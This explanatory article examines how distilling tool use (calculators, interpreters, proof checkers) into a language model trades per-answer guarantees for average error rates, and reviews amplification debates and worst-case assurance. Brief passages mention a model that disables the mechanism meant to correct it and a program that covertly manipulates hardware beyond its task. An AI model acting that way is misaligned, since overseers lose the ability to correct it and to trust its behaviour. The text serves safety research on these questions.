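# What happens to a tool's guarantee when a model learns to answer without the tool

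## What a checked answer is and how it gets into a model's weights

Language models write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and they make mistakes on questions that require exact computation. Developers therefore often connect a model to an outside program, such as a calculator, an interpreter that runs code, or a proof checker that tests every step of a formal proof. Such a program is a *checker* if it judges answers by fixed rules that people can inspect. When every answer has to pass the checker before it reaches the user, the user has a *per-answer guarantee*, which means that whatever the checker certifies holds for this answer, not just most answers like it.

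Calling a tool takes time and ties a product to another piece of software, so developers also train models to give the same kind of answer without the call. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model (the *student*) learns to reproduce in a single pass what a slower or better-equipped system (the *teacher*) produced. The student may be more accurate than the teacher, but its accuracy is described by an *average error rate*, the share of wrong answers over a stated set of questions, which doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. How much of the tool's guarantee remains after training depends on what the tool certified and on whether anything still checks the answers once the model produces them from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

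### Amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano proposed a well-known method in AI safety research that alternates between a slow, trusted system and a fast imitation of it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out a formal version. A human expert H breaks a question into subquestions, several copies of a model X answer them, and H combines the results. This composite of H and the copies is slower than X alone but somewhat better. X then trains on the composite's questions and answers until it can give similar answers by itself. H next works with copies of the improved X, which makes the composite better again, and the cycle repeats. *Amplification* is the step that makes a system more capable by giving it extra resources when it answers. Here the resources are the copies of X, but a calculator or more computing time would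 also count.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, summarizes the scheme as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human answering questions with access to M.

To be safe as well as increasingly capable, the scheme must start from a system that people trust, and both amplification and distillation must preserve alignment, meaning roughly that the system goes on trying to do what its overseers want. If they do, each later model inherits alignment from the one before, but if either step loses some of it, the loss can accumulate. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can make distillation safe. Hubinger's version has Amp(M) also inspect M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the target of imitation changes, rather than assuming that distillation is safe.

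According to Christiano and colleagues, the division into subquestions is "discarded as an artifact of training" during distillation, and the trained model may solve the task in a quite different way, with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They count this flexibility as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. It is a drawback for a guarantee, however, because if people trusted the teacher's answer because of how the teacher arrived at it, that reason does not apply to the trained model's answer.

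The scheme is meant for tasks that nobody can score directly, such as designing a transit system. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) contrasts these with goals that a program can evaluate, such as winning at Go or sorting a list of numbers. A program can also evaluate the tasks that calculators, interpreters and proof checkers do. These tasks are easier to study because a fixed program can count the errors in the student's answers after training.

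### What each tool certifies

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an answer that violates its specification. Soundness is only as useful as the specification, which is usually narrower than the question the user had in mind.

A calculator guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but not that it was the right calculation to do. Suppose a coat costs 80 euros after a 20% discount and a customer asks for the original price. If a model uses the calculator to multiply 80 by 1.2, it gets 96. The multiplication is correct, but the original price was 100 euros.

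In *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, tools built on SymPy, a program library for exact symbolic mathematics. They tested it on 50 of the hardest questions from each of six categories of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy rose in all six, but only to between 28% in precalculus and 80% in algebra. The model still set up the wrong equations or called the tools badly, even though the algebra was exact.

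An interpreter certifies that this code, run on this input, gave this output. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) collected 960 responses from a model that writes and runs code as it reasons, using problems from AIME, a selective American school contest. Of these, 345 were right and 615 wrong, and in 36.0% of the wrong ones all the code had run without error. Those counts imply that all the code ran cleanly in about 430 responses, of which slightly fewer than half were right. Where some of the code failed, about a quarter were right. A clean run is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but far from a guarantee. Bai and colleagues also say that the runnable but flawed code misled the model into its wrong answers. That is plausible, but the counts show only that clean code and wrong answers occur together. Adding tests strengthens the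 guarantee, because the interpreter then confirms that the program gave the expected result on each test, though not that it would do so on other inputs.

A proof checker gives the strongest certificate, that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but it does not certify that the statement matches what the person meant. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that subtracting 5 from some natural number smaller than 5 gives 0. The proof is valid, but the same claim in ordinary English is false. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original.

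Many "tool-using" systems also leave the final answer unchecked. In Huang's and Bai's experiments, the tool did a step in the middle of the model's reasoning, then the model wrote the final answer, and no program decided whether to release it. Such a system has a guarantee for each computation it hands to the tool but none for the answer as a whole, so distillation can remove less of a guarantee from it than from a system that runs every final answer through a checker.

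### Three places for the checker

Developers can run the checker on every answer the deployed model gives and withhold any that fail. Only this arrangement gives a guarantee for each answer.

Developers can instead use the checker only during training, either to filter the student's training examples or to provide reward. The certificate then shows that those training answers met the specification. This training often improves the student, but the certificate doesn't cover its answers to new questions, which haven't been checked.

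Developers can also leave the checker out and train on whatever text they have. As with a checker used only in training, the user gets an answer that nothing has tested. The two methods can differ greatly in how often their answers are right, but that rate is an average and doesn't guarantee any single answer.

### Routes into the weights

The simplest method is to imitate accepted answers. The teacher generates solutions, the checker discards those that fail, and the student trains on the rest. Huang and colleagues filtered solutions this way, keeping only those whose final answer matched the dataset's answer key. A filter on final answers also accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and the student learns that reasoning too.

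Reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy. The model tries a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. They also left the interpreter's output out of the training loss, so that the model would learn to use results rather than predict them. Rewarding correct answers does not by itself make the model stop using the tool. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that tool calls per problem increased under such a reward, from 2.2 to 6.8 in one model with 7 billion parameters.

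One way to get checked answers into a model's weights is to train it on the tool's work rewritten as prose. In Huang and colleagues' pipeline, a language model takes each tool call and solves the same small problem in words. One of their examples asks how many circles of radius 3 can touch two given circles. SymPy solves a pair of equations for the possible centres, and the rewriting model must replace that call with worked algebra. A second model compares its result with SymPy's output and allows up to three retries, and a third merges the pieces into one continuous solution. The student trains on 11,600 such solutions, none of which contains a call. A language model checked these solutions against SymPy's output, and only at the replaced calls.

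In *self-distillation* the teacher and the student are the same model, and only the teacher sees the *privileged information*, such as a tool's output or a verified solution. Write x for the question, h for the part of the answer the student has written so far, and O for the tool's output. The model computes its probabilities for the next token twice, with O in view and without it, and training reduces the divergence

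D( π(· | x, h, O) ‖ π(· | x, h) ),

which pulls the unaided prediction toward the informed one. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, do this with tools that read text, find objects or parse charts in images. At the start of training every tool call goes through. The training environment then withholds more and more of the calls, and each time it does, the model has to write down what it expects the tool to return. The real tool runs out of the model's sight, and the model earns a reward when its guess agrees with the real output.

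There is a limit to what students trained this way can absorb. Cui and colleagues separated questions where the tool computes something from information already in the model's input from questions where the tool brings in new information, for example by zooming into a sharper copy of the picture. They trained one model with tools and one without, then tested both without tools and measured the share of questions that only the tool-trained model could answer. That share peaked at about 19% when the information was already in the input, but stayed at about 2%, which they treat as noise, when it was not. Arithmetic is in the first group because the numbers are in the question, while measurement is in the second. *SpatialOPSD* (2026), which distils a coding agent's work on spatial questions, has its summaries quote every value a tool returned word for word, because the tool-free student "can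 never recompute" it.

The most direct way to get a model to answer without the tool is to penalize it for calling the tool. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) applies a penalty that grows with the number of calls, but only to correct attempts at easy problems. It counts a problem as easy if the model solves it in more than a fifth of its attempts, so the penalty also discourages calls on some problems that the model usually gets wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, average calls per problem fell from 0.83 to 0.02 in the paper's larger model, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the 2024 AIME problems, calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45.

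Other designs penalise tool calls that weren't needed. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a language model judge each call and penalises those a competent model could have answered without, such as calls for trivial arithmetic. This is a sensible way to save computation but an odd way to treat a check, because a check is never needed to produce the answer and is useful when a competent model makes a mistake. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

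### A thousand questions

In an invented example, a teacher answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A sound checker that also accepts every right answer rejects the other 200. A student trained on checked answers then answers the same 1,000 questions without the checker and gets 900 right.

| Arrangement | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
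| Teacher, no checker | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Teacher, checker on every answer | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Student, no checker | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Student, checker on every answer | 900 | 0 | 100 |

The unchecked student gives 900 correct answers and the checked teacher 800, so the student is better by the usual measure. But the student also gives 100 wrong answers, with nothing to mark them, whereas the teacher gives none and withholds 200 answers. If a right answer is worth 1, a withheld answer 0, and a wrong answer −c, the teacher scores 800 and the student 900 − 100c, so the student is better only if c is below 1. That may well be true for homework hints, but it is not true for drug doses, where withholding the 200 answers is better.

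The guarantee was lost because the answers were no longer checked, not because of distillation itself. In the last row of the table, the same student with the checker still attached delivers 900 right answers and no wrong ones.

The most visible loss is the option to reject an answer. When a checker rejects 200 drafts, the operator can try again, ask a person or give no answer for each one. The student's output may include a statement of uncertainty, but the same model produces that statement, and it can also be wrong.

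A tool also leaves a log of its inputs and outputs, and an auditor can run the same input again. A student model that answers directly leaves no such log. The method of Cui and colleagues trains the model to write its own text in place of the tool's output. That text may be accurate, but it is still a prediction of what the tool would have returned.

A less obvious loss is independence. A calculator does not fail on the sums that the model finds hard, so asking the model to double-check its own work does not replace the calculator. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and a separate checker with unrelated weaknesses has a *false-accept rate* (the share of wrong answers it lets through) of one in ten. Then about 1 wrong answer in 100 reaches the user. If the model checks its own answers and has the same weaknesses as before, all 10 may get through.

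### Correctness and safety

An answer is correct if it meets its specification, whether or not it is safe. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are correct but dangerous, and a wrong answer to a crossword clue is harmless. Correctness also differs from alignment, which in Christiano's sense concerns what a system is trying to do. A well-meaning assistant can still get a sum wrong, and a student model's perfect score in arithmetic is no evidence about its aims.

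Correctness matters for safety when something acts on the answer before a person looks at it, as when an infusion pump takes its dose from a model. It also matters when the specification is itself a safety property, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory, or when people rely on checked answers to supervise another system. In these cases the checker was all or part of the safety measure, and a student that replaces it and is right 99 times in 100 does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

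## Theory: what guarantee can remain once the checker is gone

A per-answer guarantee and an average error rate are different kinds of mathematical statement. Write x for a question, y for an answer, and R(x, y) for the statement that y meets the specification for x. Soundness of a checker V then means that

for every x and every y: V accepts (x, y) ⇒ R(x, y) is true.

The student is a function f that turns a question into an answer. Once it works without the checker, testing can at best support a bound of the form

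P[ R(x, f(x)) is false ] ≤ ε, for x drawn at random from D,

where D is some stated distribution of questions, such as last year's customer queries, and ε is a small number. Soundness covers every question, and it doesn't matter whether y came from a good model, a bad model or a person trying to slip a false answer through. The error bound covers one model and one source of questions, and it can be true of a student that gets a particular question wrong every time.

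A checker can have a small chance of error and still give the stronger kind of assurance. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier sends random challenges to a prover before accepting a claim. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines the verifier's soundness error as its chance of accepting a false claim even when the prover chooses its strategy to deceive. For one group of tasks in that paper, the chance is below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. Because this chance comes from the verifier's own random draws, a second independent run makes it far smaller. A student's ε depends on which question arrives, so if the student is deterministic, repeating a question it got wrong gives the same wrong answer.

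A single system can have both kinds of assurance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 design by Amit and colleagues in which a trained model must convince a fixed verifier of each answer it gives. Soundness, which must hold against every prover, limits how often an accepted answer is wrong. The model's success at convincing the verifier is an average over a distribution of inputs, and it determines how often the user gets an answer.

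### Why a perfect filter is not enough

Suppose the checker is perfect and a developer trains the student only on answers that passed it. The certificate covers only the n training pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Two students could give the same answers to all n training questions, while one answers everything else correctly and the other gets some new question x₀ wrong. Both have the same training loss, so the filter doesn't rule out the faulty one. The student may also fail to reproduce the checked answers it trained on, because training only lowers the average loss and usually stops before the loss reaches zero.

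There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A developer who trains a student on a million products, all checked by calculator, has covered about 1.2% of them. Whether the student multiplies the other 80 million pairs correctly depends on whether it has learned a general procedure or a set of patterns that fit the examples.

Filtering can also change the mix of questions the student trains on. If half the questions are easy and half hard, and the teacher solves 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, then with one attempt at each question only about 17% of the accepted examples are hard. The student therefore gets the least practice on the hard questions, where the teacher most needed the checker. More attempts at those questions would reduce the imbalance but require more compute.

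Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out what a filter can achieve in a simplified setting. A generator labels points as belonging to one of two classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A filter keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ, and a simple linear classifier trains on what is left. As the amount of data goes to infinity, the outcome depends on whether p is below a breakdown point

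p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

If the generator's error rate p is below p*, the classifier's accuracy goes to 100%, and if it is above p*, accuracy goes to 0%. The filter keeps a fraction φ of correct labels and ψ of wrong ones, and p* is the error rate at which equal numbers of each survive, so that (1 − p)φ = pψ. With no filter, φ = ψ = 1 and the generator must be right more than half the time. A filter that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises p* to 0.75. With a perfect filter, ψ is 0 and p* is 1, so the generator only has to be right some of the time.

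This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on filtered data, but even its perfect case does not guarantee each answer. Feng and colleagues call the 100% figure idealized and expect it only with infinite samples. They also define accuracy as the chance of agreeing with the best possible classifier on a random test point, and that classifier makes mistakes too when the two classes overlap.

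They also measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to choose among its own answers. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the eigenvalues (characteristic numbers) of 5 × 5 matrices. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates and the researchers compared each with the true values, at least one was within 1% for 60.4% of matrices. When the model chose the candidate it rated most probable, the figure was 19.2%. The model often produced a good answer without ranking it first, and an outside check at answer time would have picked that answer out.

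### Errors over many steps

A low error rate per step can still leave most long calculations and proofs faulty. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 steps are all right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one error. To bring that down to 1%, the student would need an error rate of about one step in 100,000.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Fewer than 63% of chains contain an error if the errors cluster in a few chains, but every chain could contain exactly one if they are spread evenly. Without an assumption about how errors are related, the only general upper limit on the share of chains with an error is the sum of the per-step error rates, which is 1,000 × 0.1% = 100% and rules out nothing. Some wrong steps don't make the final answer wrong, but others leave the student with a partial solution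 unlike anything in its training data, which makes the next step more likely to fail.

If a sound checker checks every step, no accepted step is wrong, however long the chain is. But a longer chain has more chances to get stuck at a step the checker rejects.

### Measuring a small error rate

The developer has to bound ε by testing, and a small bound takes many tests. Suppose the developer runs n fresh random questions from D and the student gets them all right. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn). Setting this equal to 5% gives εn ≈ 3, so after n tests without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Certifying an error rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests with no failures.

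That figure assumes the student passes every test, which even a good model may not do. A student with a true error rate of one in 100,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. If the plan allows for one failure, the number of tests rises to about 47,000.

*Hoeffding's inequality* is a more general tool, which control engineers also use to validate learned controllers. It applies whatever number of failures the test finds. If ê is the observed error rate, then

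P[ ε ≥ ê + t ] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

For n = 30,000 and 95% confidence, the margin t is about 0.0071, or 0.7 percentage points. A run with no errors therefore bounds the error rate only below 0.7%, about 70 times the 0.01% bound that the direct calculation gives on the same data. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it allows for the largest variance that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have, and rare errors have a much smaller variance.

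| Error rate to certify (95% confidence) | Tests needed, no failures, direct calculation | Tests needed, no failures, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

The student must be tested on new questions, and the checker is still needed to mark its answers. Certifying an error rate of ε takes about 3/ε checks. If the student will answer fewer questions than that while it is in use, checking every answer takes fewer checks and gives a stronger assurance. To certify an error rate of one in 10,000, a hospital that calculates 20,000 doses a year would need 30,000 checks, which is 18 months' worth of doses. A service that gives ten million answers a day could easily run 30,000 checks, but at that error rate it would still give 1,000 wrong answers a day.

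A customer may also doubt the developer's test results. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies protocols that let a model's owner prove statistical claims about the model, for example about its calibration (how well its stated probabilities match what happens). Such a proof could save the customer from repeating the whole evaluation. The proven claim is still about a rate over a fixed distribution, as is a measured false-accept rate for a learned verifier (a neural network trained to judge answers).

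### When the questions change

The bound on ε holds for questions drawn from D, but users may ask questions from a different distribution, Q. If no question is more than B times as likely under Q as under D, then the error rate under Q is at most Bε. This is because the error rate is the total probability of the questions the student gets wrong, and moving from D to Q multiplies each of those probabilities by at most B.

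This worst case can happen. Suppose the student's error rate is one in 10,000, and one question in 1,000 is of a hard type. If all the errors fall on that type, the student gets 10% of the hard questions wrong, while the test report still shows an error rate of 0.01%. If half of a new customer's questions are hard, hard questions are 500 times as common as in the test, and the error rate rises to 5%. When Q includes questions that never occur under D, there is no finite B, and the bound gives no information about those questions.

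Someone who chooses the questions deliberately can push the error rate higher still. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, so a student that multiplies all but one in 10,000 of them correctly gets about 800 billion pairs wrong. A person trying pairs at random would find a failure after about 10,000 attempts on average, and could then submit that pair repeatedly. The error rate on those submissions would be 100%, and the original bound would still be true. A sound checker doesn't have this weakness, because soundness covers even the worst question anyone could choose.

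Even if nobody is malicious, a program that searches through thousands of designs for the one the student rates highest will tend to find designs that the student rates too highly, because the search selects for the student's mistakes.

### Repeated rounds

In Christiano's scheme, and often in ordinary practice, the student from one round helps produce the training data for the next. What happens to errors then depends on whether the checker stays.

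In a simple model, each new student copies its teacher's answers, mistakes included, and adds fresh mistakes on 1% of the questions that were still right. If the checker filters the training data in the first round only, the error rate is 1% after one round, about 10% after ten and about 39% after fifty. If the checker filters every round, it removes the old mistakes before the next student can copy them, and the error rate stays near 1%. The remaining mistakes come from the last round, and nothing checks them before they reach a user.

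The unfiltered half of this example is a crude version of *model collapse*, the decline researchers have observed in models trained repeatedly on their own output. It overstates the decline when mistakes are random, because a student model can average them out, but is about right when mistakes are systematic.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed repeated filtering for linear regression, where a model estimates a list of numbers θ* from noisy data. Their verifier has its own idea of the right values, θc, and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what θc predicts. In each round the current model generates data, the verifier filters it, and a new model is fitted to what remains. After k rounds the estimate θₖ satisfies

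E‖θₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θc‖² + noise,

with ρ between 0 and 1, and the noise term vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. With ρ = 0.9, for example, twenty rounds shrink the first term to about 1.5% of its starting value. The model therefore converges to θc, which is the verifier's opinion and not necessarily the truth. A slightly biased verifier improves the model in early rounds, because filtering reduces random variation, and later holds it back or makes it worse. Without a verifier nothing pulls the estimate in any direction. Larger samples can keep its error bounded, but it doesn't improve.

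Yi and colleagues add that even an unbiased verifier (θc = θ*) with unlimited data can't remove all of a model's error in one round, whereas Feng and colleagues find that a perfect filter and infinite data are enough. At least part of the apparent conflict comes from a difference between the two checkers. Feng's filter removes every wrong label. Yi's verifier is centred on the truth but accepts anything within a tolerance, so a wrong model's data can pass, and removing the error takes several rounds. A calculator is closer to Feng's filter, while a program that accepts code if it passes a handful of tests is closer to Yi's verifier.

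Their experiments with neural networks fit the theory fairly well. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping the 10% that a separate network judged most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, it reached 21.17, against 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality fell badly, and with weak verifiers it levelled off early or declined. A small language model that wrote news summaries improved over the early rounds of filtering and then levelled off, while an unfiltered copy stayed near its starting score. The theorem covers only linear regression, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that for language there may be no single true model to converge to.

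*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. Its procedure spends most of the labelling effort on the examples that are hardest for the model, and the paper proves that this procedure converges to an optimal language model even when almost all the non-synthetic data is poor. According to Yi and colleagues, that analysis assumes a strong and reliable measure of quality. A calculator or proof checker nearly meets this assumption, within its specification.

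### The dispute over Christiano's scheme

The same questions came up in 2018 on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. There, the property to preserve was alignment, and the overseer was a person with AI assistants. Christiano invited the criticism by offering $10,000, in *Prize for probable problems*, for the best evidence that his approach was doomed.

Christiano had proposed having several copies of a model vote, so that the majority would overrule one copy's occasional mistakes. A critic objected that voting removes only the errors that the other copies can recognize. An error they all share passes the vote, appears in thousands of copies in the next round, and enters the next model's training data in many different forms. The critic added that the human expert relies on memories the student never sees, so the student may attribute the expert's decisions to the wrong causes.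 Shared errors are less of a worry for a system with a formal checker, since a calculator doesn't make the same mistakes as the model, but the worry remains for anything the specification doesn't cover.

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, but argued that the guarantee for an imperfect copy depends on the kind of imperfection. If the copy is known to be the same person but slightly less clever, most of the assurance remains. If its outputs are only numerically close to the original's, he expected the guarantee to disappear "pretty damn fast against smart adversarial perturbations". If people merely can't tell the copy from the original, then in his view there is no assurance about anything people can't detect. His example was a program that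 solves a Rubik's Cube as requested but also manipulates the computer's memory chips to send phone signals, which testing it on cubes would never reveal.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating something exactly is generally harder than outperforming it, and his example applies directly to tool distillation. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. The imitator needs all of the calculator's abilities on top of its own. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem of hidden extras like the phone signals, but he thought it implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it.

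Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, wrote in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that he had no real objection to the distillation step beyond small errors, and that whether it works is mostly an empirical matter. He was troubled by the phrase "preserving alignment". A process could plausibly preserve a model's good behavior on the tasks and options it has had so far, but the scheme needs the next model to behave well on new tasks with more options, which is "a completely different question". In the terms used above, he was objecting to a bound established on D and then applied to Q.

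Christiano proposed handling changing questions by continuing to train on whatever questions arrive. He relied on regret bounds from online learning, the study of systems that learn while in use. *Regret* is the learner's total loss over a sequence of questions minus the total loss of the best model in some comparison class. For suitable learning methods, regret over T questions is at most about 2√(cT), where c reflects how hard the learning problem is. The bound holds even if the distribution of questions changes. If c is 100, a learner makes at most 20,000 more errors than the best model over a million questions, or 2% of the questions. Over 100 million questions, the limit falls to 0.2%.

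This answers part of the objection, but the bound has two conditions. Some model in the comparison class must do well on the questions, or the learner is only being compared with bad models. The learner must also keep receiving feedback. Christiano noted that evaluating a random fraction of the answers is enough, though with proportionally more regret, but that a system which stops learning at deployment could then perform arbitrarily badly. The regret bound therefore applies to a learner whose answers are still spot-checked, but not to one whose checker is gone.

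The bound also doesn't control when errors occur. Another participant pointed out that if the learner is currently 1,000 errors below its limit, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Christiano accepted this and said that to be sure of a good result, one would have to run the task 1,001 times. That may be fine for a task that can be repeated harmlessly, but it doesn't help with an infusion pump.

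He also conceded that the harder problem is when even a few errors are too many, in particular an error in which the model disables the mechanism meant to correct it, which retraining can't repair. He thought the difficulty of ensuring good behaviour in the worst case was among the most likely reasons his whole approach might prove impossible. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the worry as a model that performs well in training but still behaves unacceptably on some input. The post's goal, following Christiano, is a model that *always* behaves acceptably and does well *on average*. Self-Proving Models likewise makes a universal claim about the failures that matter and an average claim about everything else.

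### Proposed remedies and their cost

Christiano discussed three ways to get a worst-case assurance. One is *adversarial training*, in which an adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers then train the model on those inputs. He hoped that an overseer who is only good on average could serve as the adversary. If the overseer misses a flaw in 10% of its searches, that doesn't mean the model fails on 10% of inputs. Developers can also repeat the search, and three independent searches would all miss the flaw once in 1,000 times. But repeating the search doesn't help with a flaw that the overseer is unable to see.

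He acknowledged the main limitation. Suppose the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would then find about 23 failures, and a thousand times as much exposure in the real world would reveal about ten more.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a 2022 paper from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a small test of the method. The researchers trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, and gave human attackers a software tool to help find injuries the classifier missed. Training on those examples roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find another. One reader considered this a weak result, having hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. Doubling the effort helps against a casual attacker but is far from a guarantee.

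*Verification* in Christiano's sense means a mathematical proof that no input makes the model misbehave. For a distilled calculator, this would be a proof that f(x) equals the calculator's result for every x in some range. The student would then have a guarantee for every question in that range, with no checker at answer time. Christiano also suggested using a slow, reliable model as the specification for a fast one, which would make verification a form of safe distillation. The obstacles are the size of modern networks and, outside formal domains, the lack of anything precise to prove. A commenter added that proving a property for all inputs may take orders of magnitude more queries to the specification than training does. Christiano thought this needn't be true for properties that are easy to satisfy with a wide margin. Arithmetic has an ideal specification but no such margin, since a product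 that is off by one is wrong.

The remaining proposal was *transparency*, or examining a network's internals for signs of how it might fail. The same commenter considered this an extra layer of safety rather than a source of guarantees, because nobody could be sure it had revealed every failure. That seems right here. Finding a recognizable multiplication procedure inside a student would be good evidence that the student generalizes, but other parts of the network could still interfere with the procedure on some inputs.

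Even if one of these methods worked, a system built with it might take too long to develop. Another participant argued that training restricted to what humans can trust would be outcompeted by unrestricted training, and guessed that there was only a 5% chance that an aligned system built this way would take at most twice as long to develop as an unrestricted one, and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long. Christiano had said there was perhaps as much as a 50% chance that his basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art systems of one common type.

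### An attempt at a formal definition

Alek Westover, working with Nathan Sheffield, tried to define safe distillation in terms of complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need. A smaller distilled circuit is meant to replace a large circuit that takes a lot of computation to run. Alice has the distilled circuit and wants to convince Bob, who has even less computing time, of what the large circuit would output on a given input. If she could always do this, Bob would have a guarantee for each answer without anyone running the large circuit.

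A known result makes this seem more plausible. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum devised an interactive proof for a broad class of computations. The verifier does far less work than the computation requires, but the prover does at least as much. Westover wanted the prover to do little work too.

He required that some short proof convince Bob whenever the large circuit outputs 1, and that no proof convince him when it outputs 0. Suppose such a scheme existed for every large circuit with a short description. Bob could then find the circuit's output by guessing a proof and checking it, since some guess would pass exactly when the output is 1. A machine that is allowed lucky guesses could therefore replace any such long computation with a short one, which complexity theorists believe is impossible. So a scheme that meets the definition almost certainly can't exist.

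The argument rules out a scheme that works for *every* large computation, but a scheme could still work for problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is slow, but if a student guesses them, one multiplication can check that their product is right. Westover and Sheffield also considered a weaker definition, under which the distilled circuit only needs a low probability of catastrophe over some distribution of inputs, and found that it also seemed unworkable.

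## Experiments: training a model to do a calculator's or interpreter's work

Cui and colleagues found that student models learn to do a tool's work mainly when the input already contains the necessary information, as it does for calculators and for interpreters running self-contained programs. A model that gets 4,817 × 6,239 wrong has all the information it needs but fails at the computation. In principle, a student could learn to do everything such a tool does, within the limits set by its network's depth and the length of the answers it can write.

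### Depth and length

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of sequential work before producing the next one. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the network's internal numbers have limited precision, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve with gates that take a majority vote. Multiplying two whole numbers belongs to TC⁰ however long the numbers are, so fixed depth alone doesn't rule out doing a calculator's work. Running an arbitrary program almost certainly lies outside TC⁰. A program may take a thousand steps that each depend on the previous result, and a million on a longer input, while the number of layers stays the same.

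A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes goes back in as input, and the model runs through its layers again to produce the next one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proved that a transformer with enough written steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. "Answering without the tool" can therefore mean giving the result straight away or writing out the working first, which lets a model solve a much wider range of problems.

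Training may not find a procedure even if the network could represent it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, to multiply without writing out the intermediate steps. Ordinary training failed beyond four-digit numbers. When they started with the steps written out and gradually removed them, the model multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. That is impressive for such a small model, but at best about one product in a hundred was still wrong.

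### What a tool adds to the reachable solutions

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue formally that tools enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach. They count a solution as reachable if the model produces it with at least some small probability ε. Their main proof imagines a problem that needs the output of a *random oracle*, a black box that assigns each input a random string of m bits and repeats the same string whenever it gets the same input. A model connected to the oracle looks the string up, and a model without it has to guess, so

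q(y) = p(y) · 2⁻ᵐ,

where p(y) and q(y) are the chances of producing the solution y with and without the tool. With m = 256, a guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts.

The proof is valid, but it concerns missing information. A random oracle follows no rule, so no amount of computation could reproduce its output, which makes it more like a private database than a calculator. Lin and Xu describe it as an idealization of cryptographic functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 has a published procedure that a model could carry out step by step, given enough tokens and no mistakes.

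Their argument from token budgets applies better to calculators and interpreters. A program that checks every number up to N takes a few dozen tokens, whether N is ten or ten million. A model that does the same checks in prose has to write something for each number, so its answer gets longer as N grows. Whatever the length limit, the prose will exceed it when N is large enough, while the program will still fit.

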